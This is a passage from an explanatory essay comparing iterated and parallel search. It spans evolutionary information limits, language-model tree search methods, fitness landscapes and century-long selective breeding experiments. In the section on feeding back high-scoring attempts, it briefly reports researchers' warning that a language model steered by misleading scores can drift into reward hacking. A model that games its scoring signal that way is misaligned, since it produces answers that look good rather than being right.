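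Suppose G is 10,000. Random genomes have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and removing the worse half raises the average by about 40. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genomes and restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. Without recombination, good bits that arise in separate lineages cannot be combined in one genome.

When the genomes start out random, MacKay's gain of 40 good bits in the first generation adds only about half a bit of KL divergence. But once 60% of the bits are good, a generation that gains another 40 or so adds more than 20 bits of divergence, so the difference in units does not fully explain the conflict with Worden's limit.

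Worden dismisses the model because real genes don't make independent contributions that add up. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme in it to work, so he argues that fitness is at least a product of the genes' effects. That alone doesn't justify his limit, because MacKay's selection rule uses only the ranking of genomes, and a product of positive factors ranks them the same way as the sum of their logarithms. Worden's stronger argument concerns complex organs, whose parts may be useless until they fit together. In that case, partial progress doesn't increase fitness. He also concedes that his own 1995 proof was not rigorous.

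Hledík and colleagues prove more generally that the information gained per generation is at most k·N·C, where N is now the population size and k is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring. C measures variation in fitness as the KL divergence between the distributions of parents chosen with and without selection. This bound allows information to accumulate up to N times faster than the early limits did, because it counts every choice of parent in the population.

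A population approaches the higher rate only when selection on each gene is weak. Forcing a single variant to take over in one generation yields one bit per unit of C, which is why earlier calculations gave strict limits. Weak selection can yield up to N bits per unit, and many weakly selected genes can together hold a lot of information. In one simulation with 40 individuals and 1,000 genes, each gene held 0.09 bits, but together they held 88. With a human-like effective population of 10,000 and C at 0.03, the formula would allow 600 bits per generation. That is enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, although Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen.

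In one set of simulations, populations without recombination maintained less information for the same amount of selection. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) likewise reports that sexual populations outperformed asexual ones in simulations of many models. But recombination can be a disadvantage when success depends on particular combinations of genes, because it breaks up those combinations.

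Evolutionary search can also use recombination. FunSearch's prompts contain two earlier programs, so the language model can combine a good idea from each, though it may also combine parts that don't work together. Hill climbing with a single program has to find every improvement within one lineage.

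## Tree search and the value of judging partial answers

Hill climbing and evolutionary search build on finished candidates. Tree search applies the same kind of selection within a single answer, with each step of the answer acting as a round. It selects among openings, then among continuations of the openings it kept.

### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search uses a predictable amount of compute. If it keeps W partial answers, tries b continuations of each and runs for d steps, it scores about W·b·d partial answers. But it can't undo a choice, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*. Once every answer in the beam contains a mistake, all later steps build on mistakes. A wide beam only partly protects against this. In *ETS*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that standard beam search tends to narrow to a few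 similar lines of reasoning, which lowers accuracy even at large widths.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree, so it can return to an earlier branch. Starting from the top, it repeatedly moves to the continuation with the highest value of

average score + c · √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where n counts the visits to that continuation, N counts the visits to its parent, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the parent has 90 visits. One continuation averages 0.7 over 80 visits and another averages 0.5 over 9. Their totals are 0.94 and 1.17, so the search tries the weaker-looking one again. If more visits don't improve its average, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to the other.

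This flexibility requires a lot of computation. With ten continuations per step, a ten-step tree contains ten billion complete answers. According to Xu and colleagues, a search with limited compute often uses it up on the first few layers, and the model then writes the remaining steps in one unguided pass.

### Ten steps, each right one time in ten

Suppose an answer has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. Parallel sampling then needs about ten billion (10¹⁰) complete answers to get one that is fully correct. With a perfect judge of partial answers, the search can redraw each step until it is right. That takes about ten draws per step, or 100 in total, because the draws needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

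A fixed 50 draws per step, or 500 in total, gets all ten steps right 95% of the time. The same amount of text would make 50 complete answers, for which the limit on KL divergence is 2.9 nats. By the chain rule, the limit for step-by-step selection is ten times as high, at 29 nats. Here the limit applies directly to the distance from the base model, because picking a random draw at every step would reproduce the base model's output. But the length of the answer caps the total, since this search has only ten steps to select, whereas hill climbing can always run another round.

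The saving depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge also accepts one wrong step in ten, only 53% of the accepted steps are right, and about one finished answer in 600 is fully correct. Finding a fully correct answer then takes about 32,000 draws. If the judge can't tell right steps from wrong ones, the search again needs ten billion answers.

Few tasks have a perfect judge, but formal proof is one of the better cases. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes searches in which each node is an unfinished proof and its remaining goals. A proof checker can confirm that every step so far is valid, but a valid step may still lead to a dead end.

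### Coverage per token and per answer

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses beam search that judges each partial answer simply by its likelihood under the base model. A reward model scores only the finished answers.

They assume that each question has one best answer. The token-level coverage coefficient is 1 divided by the probability that the base model writes the right next token when all earlier tokens are right. The sequence-level coefficient is the product of the token-level coefficients over all L tokens. A larger coefficient means lower coverage. If each step in the example above were a single token, the token-level coefficient would be 10 and the sequence-level coefficient would be 10¹⁰.

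Published guarantees for best-of-n require a number of complete answers that grows with the sequence-level coefficient, which can grow exponentially with length. He et al. prove a much lower requirement for a filtered beam search, which discards any token that comes up too rarely among its samples. If C is the largest token-level coefficient, b is the beam width and L is the answer length, the total number of token draws grows roughly as b·L³·C. Doubling the length multiplies this total by eight, whereas it squares the sequence-level coefficient if all tokens are equally hard.

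Without the filter, beam search can need about C² draws for each partial answer. He et al. construct a case in which beam search with C²/16 draws or fewer loses the right answer at least half the time. There are so many possible wrong first tokens that a search drawing N tokens rarely draws the same one twice, so it estimates the probability of each one it draws as 1/N, which is far too high. Only two tokens can follow each wrong one, so two-token wrong openings score about 1/(2N), while the right opening has a true probability of 1/C². If N is too small, the wrong openings fill the beam. With C at 100, even 625 draws are too few. The construction then needs far more than 100 million options per step, which is more than any language model's vocabulary has, although there are easily that many possible lines of code.

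The guarantee for filtered beam search also depends on a prefix condition. At every length, the opening of the right answer must be more likely than any other opening by a fixed margin per token. Without this condition, a beam of width one in some cases discards the right path at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. A wider beam can tolerate exceptions as long as there are fewer of them than places in the beam.

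This condition limits what the result can show about extreme outcomes, because it implies that the best answer is already the base model's most likely answer, even if its probability is only 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee doesn't cover a good answer that is less likely under the base model than some bad one. He and colleagues also analyse a version that has no reward model and returns the most likely answer it finds.

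The bound on how far the final answer falls short also includes a term that still grows exponentially, 2ε·√C̄, where C̄ is the sequence-level coefficient and ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers. More draws don't reduce this term. With C̄ at 10¹⁰ and scores between 0 and 1, keeping it below 0.1 would require an error of less than one part in two million.

### Promising openings with low average scores

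A judge can estimate the score that a partial answer will eventually receive, rather than its likelihood. Common methods are to have the base model complete the answer many times and average the scores, or to train a second model to predict that average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can fail even when it uses the exact averages.

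In their example, an answer is a string of H bits, and the base model chooses each bit at random. A string that starts with 0 scores 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always scores 2^(1−H/2), which is about two millionths for 40 bits. At that length, random completions of a string that starts with 0 get the full score only about once in a million, so their average score is half that of strings that start with 1. Throughout the first 20 bits, every opening that starts with 1 therefore outranks every opening that starts with 0. Beam search discards all the openings that could get the full score unless its width exceeds 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. The necessary width doubles with every two extra bits.

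A program search could run into the same problem. The first lines of a clever packing algorithm may score lower on average than those of a routine one if the base model usually fails to finish the clever one correctly.

The same averages work much better as probabilities than as a ranking. A sampler that chooses each bit in proportion to them starts with 0 a third of the time. When it reaches the second half, the averages lead it straight to the zeros, so ten runs have a 98% chance of finding a perfect string. Beam search would also succeed, at any width, if its judge rated each opening by the best score reachable from it. But the best score is much harder to estimate than an average, especially if only one completion in a million reaches it.

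### Why backtracking helps

Trained judges also make mistakes, which can build up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with strings of the letters a, b and c, where a string is valid if it contains no c. The judge slightly overrates every opening that ends in a, by a factor of 1 + ε. This hardly affects any one choice, but it pushes every choice in the same direction. Once the length is on the order of 1/ε², the finished strings have a very different mix of letters from a fair sample of valid strings.

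In another example, the judge gives the right value one step late. It can't help choose the next token, so a sampler that only moves forward does no better than the base model. But once the token is in place, the judge's next values show whether it was a mistake, and a search that can delete tokens can use this information.

Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk through the tree of partial answers. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the base model's probability for that token times the judge's value for the extended answer, and the weight for deleting is the judge's value for the current answer. If the judge overrates a partial answer, the walk enters it too often. But its continuations have low values by comparison, so the walk also turns back more often.

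In the long run, these two effects cancel. If the scores of finished answers are exact and the judge's values for partial answers are right to within a constant factor, the walk returns each finished answer about as often as its score and its probability under the base model warrant. The number of moves needed to get a finished answer grows roughly as the cube of the answer's length, or as the square with a small modification.

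On a pass-or-fail task, VGB's output is therefore close to what you get by drawing complete answers until one passes. If the base model passes with probability p, both methods apply ln(1/p) nats of selection pressure, but VGB doesn't need 1/p complete answers. In practice, VGB generally took more computation than sampling that only moves forward, but its results were closer to the correct distribution. VGB's text was also more coherent in a test that asked for sentences without the letter "e".

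### Feeding back only high-scoring attempts

A finished answer can also guide the search if it is good but not yet right. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simplified model of how language models learn. The paper treats the training data as the work of several writers, and each document contains a series of answers by one writer to one question. A language model trained on these documents learns to infer which writer produced a document. Given only a question, it answers like a mixture of all the writers. If the prompt also contains earlier answers, its output shifts towards the writers most likely to have produced them.

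Best-of-n always starts from the question alone, so it draws from the full mixture of writers. Suppose the mixture contains ten equally common writers, and only one ever gives the right answer, one time in 100. A fresh attempt then succeeds one time in 1,000. If the model imitated only that writer, it would succeed one time in 100. Yu and colleagues prove that no method that chooses what to put in the prompt can do better than the best writer, and that the best-of-n requirement is higher whenever the writers differ.

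Their method scores each answer and adds it to the prompt only if the score passes a threshold. In the version they analyse most closely, the model keeps answering the bare question until it has collected enough good examples. If best-of-n would find the right answer before then, the method has no advantage. On harder questions, the number of attempts is roughly

M + √(k·(B − M)),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the number that best-of-n needs, M is the number needed when imitating the best writer, and k is the number it takes to collect the examples. With B at 1,000, M at 100 and k at 50, that comes to about 310.

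The method relies on high scores identifying the right writer. If they don't, the examples steer the model towards the wrong one and its next answers reinforce the mistake, which Yu and colleagues warn can lead to reward hacking. Even when the method works, its gains have a limit. In the example above, feedback can raise the success rate at most tenfold, however many rounds it runs, because the earlier answers only change which writer the model imitates. The theory doesn't account for the model improving on an earlier answer.

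In tests with a small Qwen3 model on five mathematics and science benchmarks, filtered feedback did better than best-of-n. Its lead held or grew with larger budgets on two of the benchmarks, but best-of-n gradually caught up on the other three. On MATH500, one of the five, Yu and colleagues also tried always feeding back the three highest-scoring answers. This worked less well than using a threshold, probably because the best three attempts at a hard problem can all be wrong.

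### Going wider or deeper

At each node in a tree of complete answers, a search can either write a new answer or revise an existing one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) presents AB-MCTS, a method that uses the scores of earlier answers to choose between these options. It estimates the range of scores each option might produce, draws one score at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results so far has a wide range, so it is still chosen sometimes. On competition programming problems, with answers scored on public test cases, AB-MCTS with GPT-4o solved more problems than repeated sampling at most budgets up to 128 calls. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed similarly up to about 64 calls, after which AB-MCTS did better.

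Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, use the remaining budget to guide the choice. Their search branches widely at first, then concentrates on completing its most promising answers as the budget runs out. They compared several methods on mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model as the judge. These are the average accuracies over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens:

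| Method | MATH500, hardest level | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 22.4% | 3.3% |
| Revising one answer repeatedly | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Repeated sampling | 42.7% | 4.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| AB-MCTS on complete answers | 32.6% | 5.0% |
| Budget-guided tree search | 43.4% | 8.7% |

On MATH500, repeated sampling beat ordinary tree search and nearly matched the budget-guided version. AB-MCTS had done better than repeated sampling on programming problems, but here it scored ten points lower. The two experiments used different models and budgets, so the comparison is loose. But they also gave the search different information. A failed test case shows that a program is wrong and often how, while a reward model can only estimate whether a piece of reasoning is sound.

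Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage when they kept the judge checking the later steps. Their method limits the number of partial answers at each depth. When one depth is full, the search stops adding branches there or at any earlier depth, which forces it to go deeper. Across four mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks with Qwen3-14B, the method averaged 45.7% with about 30,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-n averaged 38.8% with 36,000, and Monte Carlo tree search 41.2% with 115,000.

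*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) argues that tree search has an advantage over best-of-n only if there is an informative signal at each step. The warehouse manager's check gives no such signal for unfinished programs. If she searches over revisions of complete programs instead, every candidate that runs gets a real box count.

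## When stepwise gains accumulate and when they stop

Even if every revision gets a real score, a hill climber can reach a program that no revision improves. How soon this happens depends on the fitness landscape, which consists of every candidate's score and a rule for which candidates are neighbours, meaning one change apart.

A local optimum, or peak, scores higher than all of its neighbours, although much better candidates may exist elsewhere. A plateau is a connected group of candidates with equal scores, so their scores give a search no direction. The warehouse manager's box count creates a plateau wherever small edits save some space but never a whole box. Ruggedness usually means the number of peaks. A related measure is the correlation between neighbours' scores. When it is close to 1, small changes to a good program mostly produce other good programs, but when it is 0, a program's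 score gives no information about its neighbours' scores.

Sewall Wright, the biologist who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, already worried about ruggedness. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes his concern that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", even though countless other peaks are higher.

### Kauffman's NK model

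In the late 1980s, Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised a family of artificial landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. A candidate is a string of N genes, each set to 0 or 1. Each gene contributes a random number that depends on its own setting and those of K other genes. The candidate's score is the average of these N numbers.

When K is 0, each gene has one better setting regardless of the other genes, so the landscape has a single peak. A hill climber reaches it by correcting one gene at a time.

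When K is 1, two genes are enough to create a second peak. Suppose a packing program has two optional features. Feature A keeps a gap in each box for small parcels, and feature B puts small parcels only into such gaps. With A alone, the gaps stay empty. With B alone, small parcels have no gaps to go into and need new boxes. The contributions might be:

| Feature A | Feature B | A's contribution | B's contribution | Score |
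|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| On | On | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Adding either feature alone to the plain program lowers its score from 0.5, so the plain program is a peak, and the better peak is two changes away.

Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, review a version of the NK model in which such groups of genes don't overlap, which makes the peaks easy to count. Each group has K + 1 genes, and the scores of its settings are unrelated. A setting is a peak of its group if it scores higher than its K + 1 neighbours, which has probability 1/(K + 2). Each group has 2^(K+1) settings, so it has 2^(K+1)/(K + 2) peaks on average. The whole string is at a peak only when every group is, so the averages multiply. Twelve genes with K = 1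 form six pairs averaging 4/3 peaks each, so the string has (4/3)⁶ ≈ 5.6 peaks on average. The correlation between the scores of neighbouring strings is 1 − (K + 1)/N.

| K (with N = 12) | Correlation between neighbours | Average number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 84 |
| 11 | 0 | 315 |

More interaction between genes doesn't make the best candidate worse. If each contribution follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best string at K = 0 averages 0.56 per gene. Chen and Tang (2025) prove in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* that when K grows in proportion to N, the best string averages about 1.18 for large N. But a hill climber can't reach that score. With 100 genes and K at 99, the score is an average of 100 random numbers, so its standard deviation is only 0.1. A peak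 has to beat only 100 neighbours, which typically takes a score of about 0.25. As N increases, typical peaks fall towards the overall average, a problem that *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* calls the "complexity catastrophe".

A little interaction between genes can still help. *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020) reports simulations in which peaks became both more numerous and higher as K first increased, and the peaks that searches typically found got lower only as K increased further. Chen and Tang show that more rugged landscapes have exponentially many near-best strings that differ from one another in about half of their genes. Close enough to the maximum score, no series of small changes connects these strings without a drop in score.

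### When every proposal is a fresh draw

At the maximum K, neighbours' scores are unrelated, so each new proposal is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The m-th draw is a new record only if it is the highest of the first m. Each of those draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/m. The expected number of records in m draws, counting the first, is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m ≈ ln m + 0.577.

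A thousand draws produce an average of about 7.5 records, and a million produce about 14.4. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) also gives the variance, which implies a standard deviation of 2.4 records for a thousand draws. After m draws, there is a one-half chance that the next m contain no new record. On the 100-bit OneMax problem, by contrast, stepwise search needs about a thousand proposals to make the roughly 50 improvements that take it from a random string to the best one.

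*Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) recommends independent draws as a null model for studying records, and they serve the same purpose for iterated search. If a search finds improvements no faster than ln m, keeping its best candidate has given it no advantage over parallel sampling. A hundred rounds of ten unrelated proposals are equivalent to best-of-1,000, so the limit is 5.9 nats instead of 140.

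A hill climber that changes one gene at a time does even worse, because it stops once no single change is an improvement. On a random landscape, each accepted change roughly halves the share of candidates that are still better, so a climb with N genes ends after roughly log₂ N steps. For 100 genes that is about seven steps, whereas *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) gives an average climb of N/2, or 50 steps, at K = 0. Parallel sampling can still occasionally find a new best candidate long after the climber has stopped.

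### Needles, deceptive scores and no free lunch

In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0, so a search can find the needle only by chance.

A deceptive function is worse, because its score leads away from the best candidate. For example, a function might score each ten-bit string by its number of zeros, except that the string of ten ones scores 11. Nearly every improvement adds a zero, so a hill climber usually ends at ten zeros with a score of 10. It then has to flip all ten bits at once to reach the best string. If it flips each bit with probability 1/10, that happens on average once in ten billion proposals. Random guessing finds the same string on average once in 1,024 attempts.

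In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that cases like these exactly balance the easy ones. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, any two search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. If every assignment is equally likely, the scores seen so far give no information about untested candidates, so using them to choose the next candidate works no better than choosing at random.

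The theorem rules out any argument that iterated search is better regardless of the task, but iterated search may still have an advantage on the tasks people actually set. The average includes 2^1,048,576 ways to mark each 20-bit string as pass or fail, and almost all of them have no pattern that would allow a description shorter than the full list. The manager's check is a short program, so its scores are far from typical. But the ten-bit deceptive function also has a very short description, so a short description doesn't guarantee that a task is easy to climb, and each real task has to be measured.

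### What measured landscapes look like

Biologists have the most complete measurements, because they can build every combination of a few mutations. *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) examines five mutations that together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The researchers built all 32 combinations and measured their resistance. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but only 18 of these increase resistance at every step.

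The other orders fail because some mutations help only in combination. G238S makes an enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable. M182T restores stability. It has no clear benefit alone, but it raises resistance more than 20-fold when G238S is already present.

The closed routes make evolution more predictable but don't prevent it from reaching the top. The landscape has only one peak, and from every other combination at least one change raises resistance, so no uphill walk can get stuck. If mutations can also be undone, *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) counts 27 routes that rise at every step, out of 18 billion possible, and considerably more if steps may leave resistance unchanged. A hill climber also gains routes by accepting ties, which lets it drift across a plateau.

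Larger maps contain many peaks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They put almost all 262,144 possible versions into bacteria, grew the bacteria in the drug, and measured how common each version became. Among 135,178 connected versions, they found 514 peaks. Of these, 408 were worse than the natural gene, and 74 had high fitness.

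They then simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, and 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks. The median high peak was accessible from about 94,000 versions, compared with 28 for the median low peak. Reaching a high peak did not require a long detour, since the shortest uphill route averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct route had been open. All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position, and 78% of the walks that reached them acquired one of these first.

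Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether this holds more widely. They ran similar walks on six measured landscapes and recorded how often each walk ended among the highest 14% of peaks, the share that Papkou and colleagues had counted as high. The results ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. On landscapes with random scores it was about 25%, so even the worst case did somewhat better than chance. They also compared the number of peaks with the number left after shuffling the scores at random:

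| Landscape | Versions measured | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* DHFR gene | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 |
| *E. coli* sequence that starts translation | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
| Yeast transfer-RNA gene | 4,176 | 85 | 313 |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 589 |
| Bacterial protein GB1 | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 |

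The real landscapes have between 7% and 43% as many peaks as the shuffled ones. The DHFR figure is higher here because Li and Zhang included versions that Papkou and colleagues left out. The earlier paper also claimed that the 514 peaks were about as many as a completely random landscape would have. Li and Zhang corrected this to between 9% and 35% as many, depending on which scores are shuffled.

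In all six landscapes, higher peaks could be reached from more starting points. But this pattern was strongest in the fluorescent protein, where walks were least likely to reach a high peak, so it can't by itself explain the DHFR result. In simulated landscapes, ruggedness mattered far more than this pattern. Measurement error probably adds false peaks, which would make the real landscapes easier to climb than they appear. The maps also cover at most 15 variable positions, while a gene has hundreds or thousands, and extra positions can open routes around a peak.

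### Getting off a peak

The simplest remedy is to restart from a different point. If 76.5% of climbs reach a high peak, at least one of three climbs will reach one 98.7% of the time. If only 32.4% do, it takes eight climbs to raise that chance above 95%. But each new climb starts without the gains of the previous one, and choosing the best of r climbs is parallel sampling with whole climbs as the samples. This choice adds at most ln r − (r − 1)/r nats to the selection pressure of a single climb.

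A population explores several peaks at once, but its lineages share the budget, so a thousand calls split evenly among ten separate lineages allow only 100 revisions each. If the lineages compete directly, descendants of one early leader can soon replace all the others, leaving the population little better than a single lineage. FunSearch slows this takeover by dividing its population into islands, but that means using some calls on weaker programs.

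Recombination can make jumps that random changes to a single parent would be very unlikely to make. Suppose a program has 12 on/off features, including two pairs like A and B above. One parent has the first pair switched on, the other has the second, and they agree on everything else. A child that takes each feature from a random parent gets all four with probability 1/16. If we instead flipped each feature of one parent with probability 1/12, we would add the missing pair and change nothing else only about once in 340 attempts. But recombination can do harm when the parents are at different peaks for the same pair. If one has both A and B and the other has neither, half of the children get just one of the two and score below both parents.

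Larger jumps can cross the gap between peaks, but they give the search many more candidates to check. A 100-bit string has 100 neighbours one flip away, 4,950 at two flips and 161,700 at three. Scores also become less correlated as the distance between candidates grows, so long jumps from a good candidate mostly land on worse ones. A common compromise is to flip one or two bits and then climb again, which works best when good peaks lie close together. *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) describes this grouping of peaks, called a "central massif", in NK landscapes and in many practical problems. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, this grouping breaks up into separate clusters near the best solution.

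### Language-model edits as neighbours

All of these counts depend on which programs are treated as one change apart. If a change can replace only one character, almost every neighbour of a program fails to run. A language model can, in one change, rename a variable everywhere it appears, or replace one packing rule with another and adjust the code that uses it. In the two-feature example, reserved gaps are useful only if small parcels go into them, so a language model may add both features in one revision. The plain program is then no longer a peak, although no score has changed.

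The model also makes some neighbours far more likely than others. An improvement that resembles familiar code may appear in one revision out of ten. A better one may require changing only a single line and still almost never appear, because few programmers have written anything like it. Whether a program counts as a peak therefore depends on how many revisions the search can sample. If one revision in a thousand improves a program, a hundred revisions will include no improvement about 90% of the time, and the search will look stuck when it isn't. A stronger model may find the improvement in a few attempts.

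Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, use this kind of neighbourhood, in which two programs are neighbours if a language model generated one from the other. They ran evolutionary searches on six tasks, including online bin packing, and used six models on the travelling salesman task. Each run kept 20 programs and tested up to 2,000. They describe the landscapes as rugged, with many peaks of similar height and no overall slope towards one best region. On most packing and routing tasks, about 80% of the programs scored within the best fifth of the range. On the task of finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98% were far from the best, because small changes to a formula often had large effects.

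Their evidence for ruggedness is weaker than the evidence from the biological maps, because it comes mainly from plots of the programs that each search visited. On the travelling salesman task, the average program had only two to five recorded neighbours. A program with no better neighbour in the plot may be a real peak, or the model may have revised it only once or twice. Most standard measures of ruggedness need a complete map, as *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution* points out, and nobody can list every program that a language model might write.

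Liu and colleagues also varied the population size on the travelling salesman task. Searches with 2 or 5 programs stayed in small regions, while those with 10 or 50 spread out and found more varied programs. Liu and colleagues suggest random restarts or occasional long jumps for searches that revise a single program. To test directly whether a program is a peak, a researcher could ask the same model for many more revisions of it, but this would leave fewer calls for other programs.

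## What a century of selective breeding shows

The biological maps in the previous section cover at most 15 variable positions, too few to show whether stepwise gains can continue for a hundred rounds. Selective breeding acts on whole genomes, and researchers have run several breeding experiments for decades, recording each generation's results.

### The breeder's equation

A breeder measures a trait in every animal or plant, keeps the best as parents, and measures their offspring. The breeder's equation predicts the result:

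R = h² · S.

The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the average of everything measured. The response R is how far the offspring's average exceeds that same starting average. The heritability h² is the fraction of the variation that parents reliably pass on. The rest of the variation comes from soil, weather, chance and gene combinations that reproduction breaks up.

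If the trait follows a normal distribution, S equals i · σ, where σ is the standard deviation. The selection intensity i depends only on the share that the breeder keeps:

| Share kept as parents | Selection intensity i |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.40 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.06 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.95 |

*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews a University of Illinois maize-breeding experiment. The founding plants averaged 47 grams of oil per kilogram of kernel, with a standard deviation of about 4.1. If breeders keep the best fifth of the ears, these parents average 1.40 × 4.1 ≈ 5.7 grams above the mean. Heritability in the first nine generations was 0.5, so the offspring should average about 2.9 grams above the founding mean, or roughly 50 grams. The line selected for high oil actually gained 2.2 grams per generation (± 0.7) over that period.

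That is a modest step, about half a standard deviation, and a breeder can't make it much larger. Keeping one ear in a thousand instead of one in five multiplies the selection intensity by only 2.4 but requires 200 times as many ears to supply the same number of parents. Keeping fewer parents would reduce the number of ears needed, but a small group of parents carries few gene variants, and their descendants become inbred.

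The steps add up because each generation varies around a new average. Dudley estimated in 1977 that at least 54 genetic factors separated the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that the favourable version of each had a frequency of about a quarter among the founders. If the factors are independent, the probability that a founding plant had two favourable copies of all 54 was (1/4)¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁻⁶⁵. The founders carried all of these variants between them, but no field would ever have contained a plant with two copies of each. As selection makes each variant more common, such combinations become likely.

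### Maize in Illinois since 1896

The chemist Cyril Hopkins started the experiment in 1896 with 163 ears of a maize variety called Burr's White. He founded four separate lines by planting seed from the 24 ears highest in oil, the 24 highest in protein, and the 12 lowest in each. For most of the experiment, his successors kept about one ear in five. After 61 generations, the two oil lines differed by 34 standard deviations of the original population, and the two protein lines by 19. The averages of all four lines lay beyond those of any unselected maize.

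The most recent totals come from Heller (2018), in *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*, and from Dudley's review:

| Line | Average at the start | Latest average | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 20.6% in 2010 | Slightly below its level in 2000 (21.8%); ended after 108 cycles |
| Low oil | 4.7% | Almost 0% | None after generation 76 |
| High protein | 10.9% | About 30% | No upward trend from 1978 to 2017; 116 cycles completed |
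| Low protein | 10.9% | About 5% | None after generation 76 |

The low-oil and low-protein lines stopped declining, probably because they had reached physical limits. Oil can't fall below zero, and a kernel with much less than 5% protein may not be able to grow. Seeds from both lines germinated poorly.

It is harder to say when the high-protein line stopped improving. Heller's longer record shows a plateau, although older reviews, including *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, describe the high lines as still responding. Annual averages also reflect weather, soil and changes of measuring instrument, so Heller grew stored seed alongside the current line in 2015. Plants from 1964 seed averaged 22.2% protein, plants from 2001 seed 29.2%, and the current line 26.8%, although floods had hit the current line's plots harder. The line clearly improved between 1964 and 2001 but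 shows no sign of improvement since.

The high-protein line still has variation left. Its ears differed in protein about as much in 2013–2017 as they ever had. When the Illinois breeders took seed from cycle 100 and selected for less protein, protein fell in both new lines, though an accidental cross may have helped lower it in one of them.

### What a single step would have taken

After 28 generations, the Illinois oil lines were 20 standard deviations apart, so the average of at least one line had moved by at least ten. Even if the breeders had analysed 163 ears per line every year, they would have analysed fewer than 5,000 per line in total. Under a normal distribution, only about one individual in 10²³ lies more than ten standard deviations above the mean. By the inequality that relates gains to KL divergence, moving the average that far requires a divergence of at least 50 nats. Parallel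 sampling would need more than 10²¹ samples to reach it.

By 2000 the high-oil line was about 41 standard deviations above its founders. The same formula gives odds of one in 10³⁶⁷, but this number has little physical meaning because no trait stays normally distributed that far out. A finite number of genes sets a maximum, and later mutations may have added variants that no founder carried. Still, the calculation establishes that measuring any feasible number of founding plants would never have revealed how high the line's oil content could go.

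### Flies, chickens and mice

In *Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations*, Weber (1996) selected fruit flies for flying against the wind. The flies entered a wind tunnel with a light at the upwind end, and on average the fastest 4.5% became parents. In two separate populations, the average apparent speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres per second in 100 generations. Gains became smaller but didn't stop. *Selection for increased flight performance in Drosophila melanogaster* (Walker, Simons and Weber) reports a speed above 220 centimetres per second after 300 generations.

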